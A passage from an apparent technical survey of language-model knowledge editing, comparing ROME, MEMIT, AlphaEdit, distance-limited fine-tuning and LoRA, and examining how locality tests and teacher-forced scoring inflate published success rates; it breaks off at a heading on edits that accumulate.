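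Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers, completes correctly. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the vector from layer 15 at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, as expected so close to the answer.

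Each layer adds two contributions to these vectors, one from attention (which moves information between tokens) and one from the MLP. Restoring a single contribution had almost no effect, so the experiment restored them over ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP contributions recovered 6.6 points and restoring the attention contributions recovered 1.6. In another test, the MLP contributions at that token were held at their corrupted values, and restoring vectors from the lowest layers no longer had an effect. Holding the attention contributions at their corrupted values did not cause a similar loss.

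From this, Meng and colleagues infer that the middle MLP layers recall a fact as the model processes the last token of the subject's name. The pattern has exceptions. When GPT-2 XL recalls that Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters in Tokyo, "Mitsubishi" is the decisive token and "Electric" hardly matters. Meng and colleagues also conjecture that any middle layer could store any given fact, and ROME edits layer 18 of GPT-2 XL for every fact.

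### Keys and values

An MLP layer contains two matrices. The first expands the layer's input into a longer vector, which passes through a nonlinear function to become k. The second, W, turns k into the layer's output, v = Wk. ROME treats W as a key-value store, with k as the key and v as the value.

Such a store is easy to build if the keys have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The matrix

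W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

returns exactly v₁ for k₁, because the other terms contain products such as k₂ᵀk₁, which are zero. A real layer receives far more distinct keys than it has dimensions. Its keys overlap, and changing the value for one of them changes the values for others.

To insert "Sawe", ROME needs a key and a value. The key is the vector k at the subject's last token, averaged over several short random texts placed before the subject so that the edit works in different contexts. Without those texts, ROME's combined benchmark score fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

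The target value v\* comes from a gradient search like MEMIT's, which adjusts the layer's output vector at that token until the model gives "Sawe" a high probability. The search takes at most 20 steps. It also penalises KL divergence from the initial model on the prompt "men's marathon world record is a". This penalty guards against what Meng and colleagues call essence drift, where an edit changes what kind of thing the model describes the subject as. In one of their examples, single-layer fine-tuning with a distance limit edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, and the model then described the island as a university campus. Once the search has produced v\*, the required change in output is r = v\* − Wk.

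The edit works in one direction only, so correcting a fact in both directions takes two edits. A model that completes "The holder of the men's marathon world record is" with Sawe after the edit may still fail to name the record Sabastian Sawe holds, because a prompt about Sawe has a different subject and therefore a different key.

### The direction of least disturbance

Many weight changes satisfy ΔW k = r, since a matrix has many more entries than this condition fixes. ROME picks the one that does least to the layer's outputs on ordinary text. Let x stand for an ordinary key and C for the average of xxᵀ over a large sample of them (Meng and colleagues call this the uncentred covariance). A change ΔW moves the output for x by ΔW x, and the average squared length of that movement is

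trace(ΔW C ΔWᵀ)

which is the disturbance. To minimise it subject to ΔW k = r, introduce a vector u of Lagrange multipliers, one for each output. Setting the derivative to zero gives, up to a constant that u absorbs,

ΔW C = u kᵀ, and so ΔW = u (C⁻¹k)ᵀ.

The condition ΔW k = r then requires u = r / (kᵀC⁻¹k), which gives ROME's formula:

ΔW = r (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The ROME paper derives its formula by assuming that pretraining made W the best least-squares fit to its stored keys and values. Nobody can check this assumption, but the formula doesn't depend on it if the aim is only to preserve the layer's current outputs.

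The change with the smallest Frobenius norm is instead r kᵀ / (kᵀk). A layer with two inputs and one output shows how much the two changes can differ. Suppose C = diag(100, 1), so ordinary keys are typically ten times as large in the first coordinate as in the second. Suppose also that the fix must change the output by 1 for the key (1, 1).

| | Smallest change | ROME's change |
|---|---|---|
| Weight change | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.01, 0.99) |
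| Length | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Disturbance | 25.25 | 0.99 |
| Output change for the key (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Output change for the key (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.99 |

ROME's change is 40% longer than the smallest change but causes about a twenty-fifth of the disturbance, because it puts nearly all of the fix on the coordinate that ordinary text rarely uses. A distance limit of 0.8 would allow the smallest change but rule out ROME's.

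Plain gradient descent also tends towards the smallest change, because its one-token step is g xᵀ and the input x is here the key k. A tighter distance limit shortens this step, whereas ROME changes its direction by replacing k with C⁻¹k. Unlike CrispEdit's K-FAC approximation, ROME has no matrix for the gradients at the layer's outputs, so it treats a change in any output as equally harmful, whether or not later layers use that output.

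Avoiding the common directions can mean moving the weights much further. If the key is (1, 0.1), the smallest change has a length of 0.995 and a disturbance of 98. ROME's change is (0.5, 5), which has a length of about 5 and a disturbance of 50. It halves the disturbance but moves the weights five times as far, which becomes a concern when many edits accumulate in one matrix. If the key is (1, 0), every change that works has a disturbance of at least 100, so ROME can't improve on the smallest change.

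### What the sample protects

Minimising an average can still leave large side effects on some keys, as the last row of the table shows. For the key (0, 1), ROME's change has almost its full effect, twice that of the smallest change. Such keys are rare in ordinary text, so they contribute little to C, but they may well belong to subjects that resemble the edited one. If the women-only marathon record has such a key, ROME is more likely than the smallest change to overwrite Assefa with Sawe. Meng and colleagues anticipated this problem when they built CounterFact, a benchmark of false facts to write into models. They paired each edit with ten prompts about similar subjects because they thought linear edits were most likely to affect those.

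ROME estimates C from 100,000 keys, one for each token, collected by running GPT-2 XL on randomly chosen Wikipedia articles. This is a sensible sample for a matrix that processes every token, including punctuation. But one mention of a little-known pole vaulter carries the same weight in the average as one "the", and most of the facts in the model don't appear in 100,000 tokens. Wikipedia text may also misrepresent the keys that occur in code or conversation. ROME therefore protects text in proportion to how often it occurs in the sample, regardless of how much losing it would matter.

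The formula also does not restrict r. The disturbance equals the squared length of r divided by kᵀC⁻¹k, so a target value twice as far from the old one causes four times the disturbance. Implementations of MEMIT address this by limiting the distance when they search for the target. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) lists a setting for GPT-J under which the vector added to the model's internal state may be at most 0.75 times as long as the state itself. This setting limits how far the layer's intended output can move, not how far its weights can move.

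### MEMIT: many facts over several layers

ROME requires the layer to return the new value exactly. With thousands of facts to write, their keys overlap and exact solutions become difficult or impossible. MEMIT, introduced by Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), instead minimises the sum of two squared errors, one for the old keys and values and one for the new. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes both methods as trading preservation against memorisation, with an equality constraint in ROME and a least-squares term in MEMIT.

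Stack the new keys as the columns of a matrix K and the required changes as the columns of R. If W already fits the old keys as well as possible, subtracting the old least-squares equations from the new ones leaves

ΔW (λC + KKᵀ) = RKᵀ, and so ΔW = RKᵀ (λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹.

The constant λ sets the weight of the old associations. The exact derivation has a sum over all the old keys where this formula has λC. A sum over n keys is n times their average, so λ takes the place of n. Choosing λ = 15,000, the typical value for GPT-J, is therefore like assuming that the layer stores 15,000 ordinary keys, each as important as one new fact. *Joint Knowledge Editing* used 4,000 for a LLaMA model. λ is a setting to tune, not an estimate, but this interpretation explains why a larger batch of edits has more weight relative to the old associations when λ stays the same.

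For a single fact, the formula reduces to

ΔW = r (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (λ + kᵀC⁻¹k)

which has ROME's direction but a shorter length. In the two-weight example with λ = 1, MEMIT's change would be about (0.005, 0.498). It delivers half of the required output change for a quarter of ROME's disturbance.

Averaged over ordinary keys, kᵀC⁻¹k equals the number of dimensions, which is 16,384 in the matrices that MEMIT edits in GPT-J. At λ = 15,000, a key with this average value would get about 52% of its required change. Keys of rare subjects should get more, because C⁻¹ is large in directions that are rare in ordinary text.

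MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, it edits layers 3 to 8, where tracing showed that MLP contributions matter. It first finds a target vector for layer 8, then works upwards from layer 3. Layer 3 is assigned a sixth of the gap between layer 8's current vector and the target. MEMIT then reruns the model, measures the remaining gap, and assigns a fifth of it to layer 4, and so on until layer 8 is assigned all that remains. Meng and colleagues say they spread the change because Zhu and colleagues found that small weight changes make a fix more robust.

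If six similar layers each make a sixth of the change, the combined weight distance is about 0.41 of what one layer would need. The benefit for ordinary text is less certain, because all six layers add their outputs to the same running vector. If their disturbances are unrelated, the combined squared disturbance is a sixth of what one layer making the whole change would cause, but if they all point the same way, it is no smaller.

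Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, argue that dividing the change among layers does harm. For 200 CounterFact facts, they added each layer's share of the change to its output, one layer at a time, in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-3-8B. The share of the last layer in the range raised the new answer's probability by nearly 1, while that of the first layer raised it by less than 0.1. This comparison puts MEMIT at a disadvantage, because the shares are meant to add up, and a sixth of the change need not raise the probability a sixth as much.

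A second measurement is stronger evidence against MEMIT. When Li and colleagues searched for a target vector separately at each layer, the result differed in direction from MEMIT's, and the difference grew with distance from the last layer. MEMIT therefore gives the early layers a share of a vector that suits a later layer. Li and colleagues also prove that an upper limit on the resulting error in the weights grows with distance and batch size, though they acknowledge that the actual error need not grow with the limit. They propose editing only the first and last layers of the range, each with its own target vector.

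In MEMIT, the rank of the change generally equals the number of facts in the batch, as Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*. Large batches therefore don't produce low-rank changes. A hundred facts give each edited matrix a change of rank 100, well above the ceiling of rank-16 LoRA. Computing edits with a formula can also be slow. *Joint Knowledge Editing* reports about nine hours for 10,000 edits to GPT-J, or about three seconds per fact. A single ROME edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds.

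### AlphaEdit: directions that stored keys do not use

In MEMIT, a large enough batch of new facts can outweigh the old ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) removes that trade-off by allowing changes only in directions that the old keys don't use. If K₀ is the matrix whose columns are the sampled keys, the weight change ΔW must satisfy ΔW K₀ = 0. The layer's output on every sampled key then stays exactly the same, however large ΔW is.

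To find such directions, the method decomposes K₀K₀ᵀ into eigenvectors, where each eigenvalue measures how much the keys use that direction. It keeps the eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero as the columns of a matrix Û and forms the projection P = ÛÛᵀ. Multiplying any weight change by P removes everything outside the kept directions. The term for old keys can then disappear from the objective, and a penalty on the size of the projected change takes its place. For a single fact, the solution is

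ΔW = r (Pk)ᵀ / (1 + kᵀPk)

When someone edits a model repeatedly, a further term protects the keys of earlier edits.

The guarantee holds exactly only if the eigenvalues are zero, which they rarely are in practice. A sample of 100,000 keys can easily span a space of 16,384 dimensions, leaving no unused directions. Fang and colleagues therefore treat every eigenvalue up to 0.01 as zero. The total squared disturbance on the sampled keys can then reach 0.01 times the squared Frobenius norm of the change. The sampled keys are therefore safe only while the change is small enough, and the penalty in the objective keeps it small.

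The cut-off also determines which edits are possible. In the two-weight example, both eigenvalues are far above the 0.01 cut-off, so P is zero and AlphaEdit would leave the weights unchanged. If the second eigenvalue were 0.001, the weight change would be (0, 0.5), which would produce half of the required output change with a disturbance of 0.00025.

As in ROME, what is protected depends on which keys are sampled, but AlphaEdit draws a sharper boundary. It treats any direction that no sampled key uses as free to change, so a fact whose key lies along that direction has no protection. Fang and colleagues describe their sample as 100,000 subject–relation–object facts from Wikipedia, while the ROME paper describes keys from every token of running text. The two samples would protect different things, because keys taken only at the subjects of facts cover more facts but leave out most of the tokens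 that the edited matrix processes.

| Method | Treatment of old keys | Assumption about the sample |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | Minimises the average disturbance | Its frequencies reflect what matters |
| MEMIT | Weighs disturbance against errors on new facts | Stored keys resemble a random sample of inputs, with λ as their number |
| AlphaEdit | Permits almost no disturbance | Directions unused in the sample are unused by other facts |

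### Testing the premise of location

The formulas require a choice of layer, which causal tracing is supposed to supply, on the reasonable assumption that a fact should be changed where the model stores it. Meng and colleagues checked this by applying ROME at each combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, with generalisation peaking at layer 18, which agrees well with the tracing results. But they compared averages over many facts. If the assumption is right, editing a given layer should also work better for the individual facts that tracing locates there.

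Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts in layers such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range of 4 to 9 where ROME and MEMIT usually edit. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at a layer as the fraction of the lost probability recovered by restoring five neighbouring MLP layers. They then applied ROME separately at nine layers, ranging from the model's first to its last, and scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved.

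At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME achieved 99% of the possible increase at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so facts edited at the same layer can't have differed much. This could be why the tracing effect explained so little of the variation in edit success. But it also explained little of the success on rephrased prompts, which varied more. The layer alone explained 27.9% of the variance there, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 30.3%. Restricting the test to the 74 facts that tracing placed most clearly in a few layers didn't change the result either.

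The result also holds for methods other than ROME. Hase and colleagues repeated the test with MEMIT and with fine-tuning of either one MLP layer or five adjacent ones, under a limit on the change to each weight (0.0001 for one layer and 0.00002 for five in the main test). They also varied the task, for instance by testing whether tracing shows where to erase or strengthen a fact. Tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points of explained variance, in a task designed to mimic tracing, where fine-tuning had to make the model give the true answer despite noise on the subject.

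Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. Since each layer adds to a running vector, an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. However, they note that swapping a Transformer's layers damages it badly, so where information enters ought to matter. The idea still fits Meng and colleagues' original conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable. Tracing fails as a way to pick the layer for a particular fact. The experiments cover two models of up to 6 billion weights and short English prompts about simple facts, so larger models or other kinds of knowledge could behave differently.

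Most of the method is unaffected, because the derivations of ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit don't use tracing and their formulas minimise the same quantities at any layer. Meng and colleagues' trials also support editing at the last subject token, independently of tracing, although Hase and colleagues note that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence. The layer becomes a setting to choose by trying edits, like a learning rate.

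The best layer to edit depends on which side effects one counts. Hase and colleagues measured essence drift by having the initial model write short descriptions of each subject and testing how much less predictable those descriptions became after the edit. Later layers generally did better on this measure, the reverse of the pattern for most other scores. Including it in the overall score reduced the differences between layers and moved the best results slightly towards the middle of the model.

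## Experiments that edit facts starting from the original model

The simplest way to compare distance limits with locate-and-edit formulas is to take an unedited model, make one edit or one batch of edits, and test the result.

### The first experiments with a distance limit

Zhu and colleagues ran most of their tests on T-REx, a set of 34,039 Wikipedia facts covering 41 relations, such as place of birth. To change a fact, they swapped its answer for another from the same relation, so Natalie Lowe's birthplace might become London instead of Sydney. For each fact, they trained the model on Wikipedia sentences with the answer blanked out, then tested it on a sentence built from a template, such as "Natalie Lowe was born in" followed by a blank. Accuracy on the changed facts therefore measures generalisation to new wording, which is harder to achieve than reliability.

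The next table adds block 0 and a distance limit to their unlimited single-block runs on 32 facts in BERT-Base. Those runs started from 50.50% accuracy, after preparatory training on all the facts. BERT-Base has twelve blocks, numbered 0 to 11. The distance limit applies to each weight separately.

| Trained block | Limit | Changed facts correct | Other facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 77.50% | 0.37% |
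| 5 | none | 77.50% | 15.09% |
| 11 | none | 82.50% | 1.12% |
| 11 | best δ | 77.84% | 43.40% |

In block 11, the limit lowered accuracy on the changed facts by less than five points and kept accuracy on the other facts 42 points higher than it was without the limit. But accuracy on the other facts was still 7.1 points lower than before the edit. Across all 34,007 of them, that is a net loss of about 2,400 facts, or 75 for every fact the edit was meant to change.

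The effect of δ is clearest in a second set of runs, which edited block 0 of ordinary pretrained BERT-Base without the preparatory training. Before editing, this model gets 28.85% of the facts right.

| Limit per weight | Changed facts correct | Other facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.63% | 27.78% |
| 0.002 | 58.13% | 23.51% |
| 0.004 | 71.25% | 17.69% |
| none | 75.00% | 0.30% |

Loosening the limit from 0.001 to 0.002 raises accuracy on the changed facts by 42.5 points and lowers it on the others by 4.3. Doubling the limit again, to 0.004, gains 13.1 points on the changed facts and loses 5.8 on the others. Removing the limit gains less than 4 points on the changed facts and loses 17 on the others. At the tightest limit, there is little sign that the model learned the changes, since even a model with random weights, trained on the same 32 facts without a limit, got about 20% of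 them right.

Zhu and colleagues used the average of the two accuracies to choose δ, and this average is highest at 0.004. It gives 32 facts as much weight as the other 34,007. One could reasonably prefer the trade-off at 0.002, but if every fact counted equally, the fix would not be worth making at any of these settings.

Zhu and colleagues also trained all the blocks at once, with a separately chosen δ, but training only the best single block gave a better average. This is the closest any experiment in this section comes to full fine-tuning. The result agrees with the earlier estimate that the ceiling on damage grows with the number of trainable weights, but that can't be the whole explanation, because each setup had its own limit. As they point out, one block under a loose limit can reach models that the whole network under a tight limit can't, and vice versa.

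Training a single block has an advantage only when few facts are changed. With 512 changed facts, limited training of block 11 got 69.86% of them right, but the model still answered only 14.71% of the other facts correctly. Block 0 did better on both, with 72.85% and 21.06%. On a second dataset, zsRE, with up to 2,048 changes, accuracy also fell as the number of changes grew, and it fell more on the other facts. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the small capacity of one block. If they are right, a method that protects other facts by training very few weights will run out of capacity as the number of changes grows.

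The distance limit did about as well alone as it did when training also included some of the unchanged facts. For the 512 changes, Zhu and colleagues kept the limit and made up half of each batch from sentences about unchanged facts. With block 0, this raised accuracy on the changed facts by half a point and lowered accuracy on the others by 2.5 points. Training went through the changed sentences ten times but covered only about a tenth of the unchanged ones, so the changed facts still dominated. For 32 changes in block 11, accuracy with mixing was 74.31% on the changed facts and 46.47% on the others, against 77.84% and 43.40% without it, so each version was better on one measure.

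Storing facts outside the ordinary weights did not remove the trade-off between correcting changed facts and preserving the others either. In FaE, the Transformer uses a separate table of facts. Rewriting only the table entries corrected 46.88% of the changed facts without lowering accuracy on the others. Training the weights that connect the table to the model's predictions raised this to 75.00% but lowered accuracy on the other facts by 3 points. Zhu and colleagues consider this no better than BERT-Large, which they report reached 77.50% with a loss of less than 4 points. That figure is hard to reconcile with their summary, which gives BERT-Large's best result as 72.80% with a loss of 6.7 points.

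### What the limit bought and cost on CounterFact

Meng and colleagues tested the limit on larger models, one edit at a time. They compared three ways of changing a single MLP matrix: fine-tuning without a limit, fine-tuning with a limit on how far each weight could move (the baseline that later became FT-L), and ROME. They made 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL and 2,000 to GPT-J, each inserting a false fact from CounterFact.

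An edit is reliable if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one. Generalisation is the same test on two rephrasings of the prompt. The locality test uses prompts about other subjects that share the true answer. For example, if the edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, the model should still give Paris a higher probability than the new location when asked where the Louvre is.

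| Model and method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning, no limit | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning, limit of 0.0005 | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning, no limit | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning, limit of 0.00005 | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
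| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

The limited runs kept 30 more points of locality in GPT-2 XL and 68 more in GPT-J. They lost 39 and 49 points of generalisation, and hardly any reliability. After an edit meant to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the limited model described him as developing vaccines when the prompt was about his collaborators, but reverted to describing him as discovering radium when the prompt began "My favorite scientist is".

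The limit reduced performance on rephrased prompts much more here than Zhu's limit did on differently worded tests. The training data probably explains much of the difference. T-REx has an average of 38 training sentences per fact, whereas Meng and colleagues trained on one prompt. A tight limit allows little change beyond what is needed to fit the training prompts, and a model can fit a single prompt without learning to answer other wordings. If this explanation is right, adding rephrasings to the training data should recover much of the lost generalisation without loosening the limit, though these experiments don't test that.

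The two fine-tuning runs also differed in which layer they changed. In GPT-J, fine-tuning without the limit changed layer 21, and fine-tuning with it changed layer 0. In GPT-2 XL, they changed layers 1 and 0 respectively. Meng and colleagues chose the layers by sweeps on 50 facts and tried only three values of the limit. Both runs used a learning rate of 0.0005, ten times the limit used for GPT-J, so the first Adam step of the limited run could already move most weights as far as the limit allowed.

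Freedom to move further from the initial weights can't by itself explain why ROME did better. ROME wasn't held to either limit, but neither was unlimited fine-tuning, and ROME beat it on generalisation and locality in both models. Two settings are too few to map the trade-off, so it remains open how close fine-tuning would come to ROME with a better choice of limit.

ROME's lead over limited fine-tuning in GPT-J comes entirely from generalisation. Their locality scores are within the margin of error. A finer measure is the average gap in probability between the true answer and the new one on the neighbouring prompts. This gap was 7.3 points before editing, 6.8 after limited fine-tuning and 5.2 after ROME, so limited fine-tuning stayed closer to the unedited model.

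Editing a fact can also make a model's text more repetitive. Meng and colleagues scored the variety of the text that edited models wrote. In GPT-J, unlimited fine-tuning on a single fact cut the score from 622 to 388, a sign of heavy repetition, while ROME and limited fine-tuning left it almost unchanged. Fifteen volunteers compared text from those last two methods in GPT-2 XL. They were 1.8 times as likely to find ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat less fluent.

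### What the locality score misses

Locality tests can miss nearly all of this damage, depending on which prompts they use. Meng and colleagues also edited GPT-2 XL on zsRE, where the locality prompt is a random unrelated fact. The unedited model got 24.2% of these prompts right, compared with 23.2% after unlimited fine-tuning, 23.4% after limited fine-tuning and 24.2% after ROME. On CounterFact, where the locality prompts are about neighbouring subjects, unlimited fine-tuning cut the score from 78.1% to 40.4%.

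The neighbour test can also miss unwanted changes, because it compares only two answers. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome and the model now places the Louvre in London, the edit still passes as long as the model rates Paris as a more probable location for the Louvre than Rome. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) call such comparisons too permissive for this reason in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*

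They find the opposite fault in tests that require an exact answer, which can't detect the loss of knowledge that the unedited model never got credit for. When they asked an unedited Llama-3-8B 2,000 of zsRE's locality questions, it agreed with the dataset's answer on only about 33% of them. Even on those, it gave the exact expected wording only 0.5% of the time, since "MIT" does not match "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

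Liu, Xu and colleagues also varied how strongly locate-and-edit methods protect old keys, which λ controls in MEMIT, and found that the usual locality scores were only weakly related to this setting. They recommend comparing the model's output probabilities before and after the edit, with KL divergence as the baseline measure. ROME and limited fine-tuning could therefore cause quite different amounts of drift in GPT-J despite their near-tie.

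### LoRA beside the single-layer methods

Neither of these comparisons includes LoRA. Huang and colleagues compared LoRA with FT-L, FT-M, ROME and MEMIT on HalluEditBench. To build this benchmark, they asked Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B questions based on Wikidata, kept the ones each model got wrong, and sampled around 2,000 per model for editing. Only FT-L, one of the two single-layer baselines, has a distance limit.

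Of the five, LoRA generally corrected the most errors, followed by ROME, MEMIT, FT-M and FT-L. Two methods that leave the weights unchanged did better still, one by putting the new fact in the prompt and the other by looking it up in a separate store. LoRA's success did not extend far beyond the edited question. On some types of reworded question, LoRA and FT-L left the models less accurate than before the edit. This is possible because a model that fails the original question may still get a yes-or-no version right before the edit.

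LoRA's locality varied by model. It ranked second of the benchmark's seven methods on Llama-2 but sixth on Mistral. On Mistral and Llama-3, LoRA, ROME, MEMIT and FT-L all changed more than 60% of the answers that should have stayed the same. FT-M had the best locality on both Llama-2 and Mistral, where it preserved about 80% of those answers, but it corrected fewer errors than LoRA. Each method has only one score per model, so these rankings don't compare the methods' full trade-offs between correcting errors and preserving other answers.

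ROME's locality is poor here, unlike on CounterFact, because the two benchmarks test different kinds of locality. CounterFact's locality prompts are about other subjects, whereas HalluEditBench's are different questions about the same subject, such as who OpenAI's chief executive is after an edit to its chief scientist. ROME's key depends on the subject's name, so "OpenAI" produces much the same key in both questions. An edit can therefore leave other subjects mostly unchanged and still alter other facts about the edited subject.

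FT-L's poor results are weak evidence against distance limits. On zsRE, it raised Llama-2's accuracy from 37.5% to 53.8%, whereas Meng and colleagues reached 92.3% with distance-limited fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL. The two experiments used different models and different training objectives. FT-L, the newer version, trains the model to predict every token of the answer from a single position, a flaw unrelated to the distance limit.

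*Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar set of methods on edits that teach a model about its user, for example that the user's hobby is cycling. FT-L is again the only method that limits how far the weights move. ROME was strong on direct questions ("What's my hobby?") but failed to generalise to rephrased questions, on which FT-M did comparatively well.

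That too seems to contradict the CounterFact results, where ROME generalised to at least 96% of the rephrased prompts. The likely reason is again the key. CounterFact's rephrasings keep the subject's name, but "What do I enjoy doing in my free time?" doesn't contain the word "hobby", so the prompt may never produce the edited key. A ROME edit to "men's marathon world record" could fail in the same way on "Who has run the fastest official marathon?" Huang, Cui and colleagues improved generalisation by editing with a cluster of synonyms, such as "pastime" and "leisure activity", and most of the gain came with the first three.

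They also measured capability after editing, on two question-answering benchmarks, a mathematics benchmark and an entailment test, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Averaged over five edits, the largest drop for ROME, FT-M or LoRA in either Llama-3-8B or OLMo-2-7B was 1.4 points, when ROME lowered OLMo's entailment score from 37.3% to 35.9%. LoRA's largest drop was on the same test in Llama, from 39.6% to 38.4%.

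These benchmarks may not be sensitive enough to rank the methods. The unedited models already score over 99% on one, and below 40% on the sentence test, which is worse than guessing if the two permitted answers were equally common. Still, one small edit plausibly does little harm to general capability with any of these methods. LoRA's clearer disadvantage was speed. It took 13.6 seconds per edit, compared with 2.0 for ROME and 0.2 for FT-M.

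### When the test supplies the answer

Many success rates in the editing literature come from tests that use teacher forcing, which gives the model part of the right answer. Suppose the right answer is "Sabastian Sawe" and the edited model would have begun with "Kelvin". The test records an error on the first name, then feeds the model "Sabastian" anyway and checks whether it continues with "Sawe". The model can therefore get much of the credit for an answer it would never have given. The test also cuts the output off at the length of the right answer, so the score doesn't drop if the model would have gone on to add "or Kelvin Kiptum".

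Liu, Xu and colleagues measured how much teacher forcing reveals about the answer. With it, Llama-3-8B predicted 37.6% of the answer tokens correctly on zsRE questions where its own answer differed from the dataset's, and 40.6% where the two matched, so the score hardly depends on whether the model has learned the fact.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, examined how this affects published success rates. They applied each edit to a fresh copy of the model and scored it with two tests. The first was the customary one. In the second, more realistic test, the model wrote its own answer and stopped by itself, and another language model judged the result. Their new benchmark, QAEdit, contains ordinary quiz and search questions, and they made edits only for questions the model had got wrong. The table gives reliability on QAEdit under the customary test and then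 the realistic one.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0% → 61.1% | 100.0% → 56.2% | 100.0% → 56.0% |
| ROME | 95.5% → 58.5% | 84.5% → 55.5% | 98.7% → 69.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% → 55.2% | 85.0% → 56.3% | 96.7% → 64.9% |

Reliability also fell on zsRE, from 95.6% to 43.8% averaged over all the methods and models, so the harder questions are not the main reason for the drop. Adding instructions to the prompt lowered the scores of these three methods by only about six points each in Llama-3, with the rest of the test unchanged. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the inflation to teacher forcing and to cutting the output at the right length.

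The realistic test also changes the ranking. FT-M scores 100% on all nine combinations of model and benchmark under the customary test, beating ROME and MEMIT every time, but under the realistic test each of the three methods comes first on three combinations. A published lead of a few points for FT-M over locate-and-edit methods on this kind of score is therefore very weak evidence that FT-M is the better method.

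The same doubt applies to LoRA's highest scores. Huang and colleagues first used three older benchmarks, on which LoRA scored 100% and FT-M at least 99.98% in Llama-2. On their own set of verified errors, FT-M scored only about 60% in Llama-2 and Mistral, which agrees well with the realistic figures above. Yang and colleagues did not test LoRA or FT-L, so it is unknown how much teacher forcing inflates the scores of those two methods.

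Supplying the answer during scoring is less of a problem for the two earlier comparisons. T-REx answers are single tokens, so the scoring cannot reveal part of an answer, and Zhu's figures are unaffected. The CounterFact scores do use supplied answers, and a reliability of 99% means only that the new answer became more probable than the true one. But the new answer was more probable by an average of over 90 points for both ROME and limited fine-tuning. The loss of generalisation under the limit is also too large to attribute to the scoring, which was the same for every method.

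### Equal distance

None of the studies cited here limits LoRA, full fine-tuning and a locate-and-edit method to the same distance from the initial weights. Studies that limit one method leave the others unconstrained, and most omit full fine-tuning.

Such an experiment would not be hard to set up. One could limit the whole model's Frobenius distance from its original weights, scale down the LoRA product and the full fine-tuning change whenever they exceed that limit, and shrink ROME's change to fit. This would put ROME at a disadvantage, because its changes are often larger and shrinking them weakens the edit. Repeating the comparison at several distances and plotting success and side effects at each would be fairer.

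Full fine-tuning could make any change that LoRA or ROME makes within the same limit. If it did worse, that would be because its training reached worse weights than others the limit allows. A better optimiser or better training prompts might close the gap without any change to the limit.

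## Experiments in which edits accumulate in one model

A developer who corrects the marathon record in a model will later have other facts to correct, and will usually want to correct them in the same model. After a thousand edits, that model can be far from its initial weights even if no single edit moved it much.

### A limit on each edit and a limit on the total

Meng and colleagues limited the change in each GPT-J weight to 0.00005. A program that clamps the weights has to compare them with a stored copy. If it makes a new copy before each edit, a weight can move by up to 0.00005 each time, and so by up to 0.05 over a thousand edits. If it keeps the copy of the initial weights throughout, no weight ever moves more than 0.00005 from its initial value. The two programs do the same thing on the first edit, so an experiment with one edit per model gives the same results with either.

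When edits accumulate in one model, the total distance from the initial weights depends on the directions of the edits. In the 4096 by 16384 matrix from the earlier example, an edit that moves every weight by the full 0.00005 has a Frobenius norm of 0.41. A thousand such edits in the same direction add up to 410, while a thousand in perpendicular directions add up to only √1000 × 0.41 ≈ 13. For comparison, the matrix has a norm of about 164 if its weights are typically about 0.02 in size. The estimated damage, ½ ΔᵀHΔ, differs even more. A thousand identical edits do a million times as much damage as one, whereas a thousand edits that don't interact through H do a thousand times as much. Real series of edits probably fall in between, because different subjects have different keys but the keys overlap.

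A limit on the total change also has a drawback, because all the edits share it. Once a weight reaches its boundary, a later edit can only leave it there or move it back, and moving it back may undo part of an earlier edit. A tight limit therefore restricts how many facts can be edited into a layer.

### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

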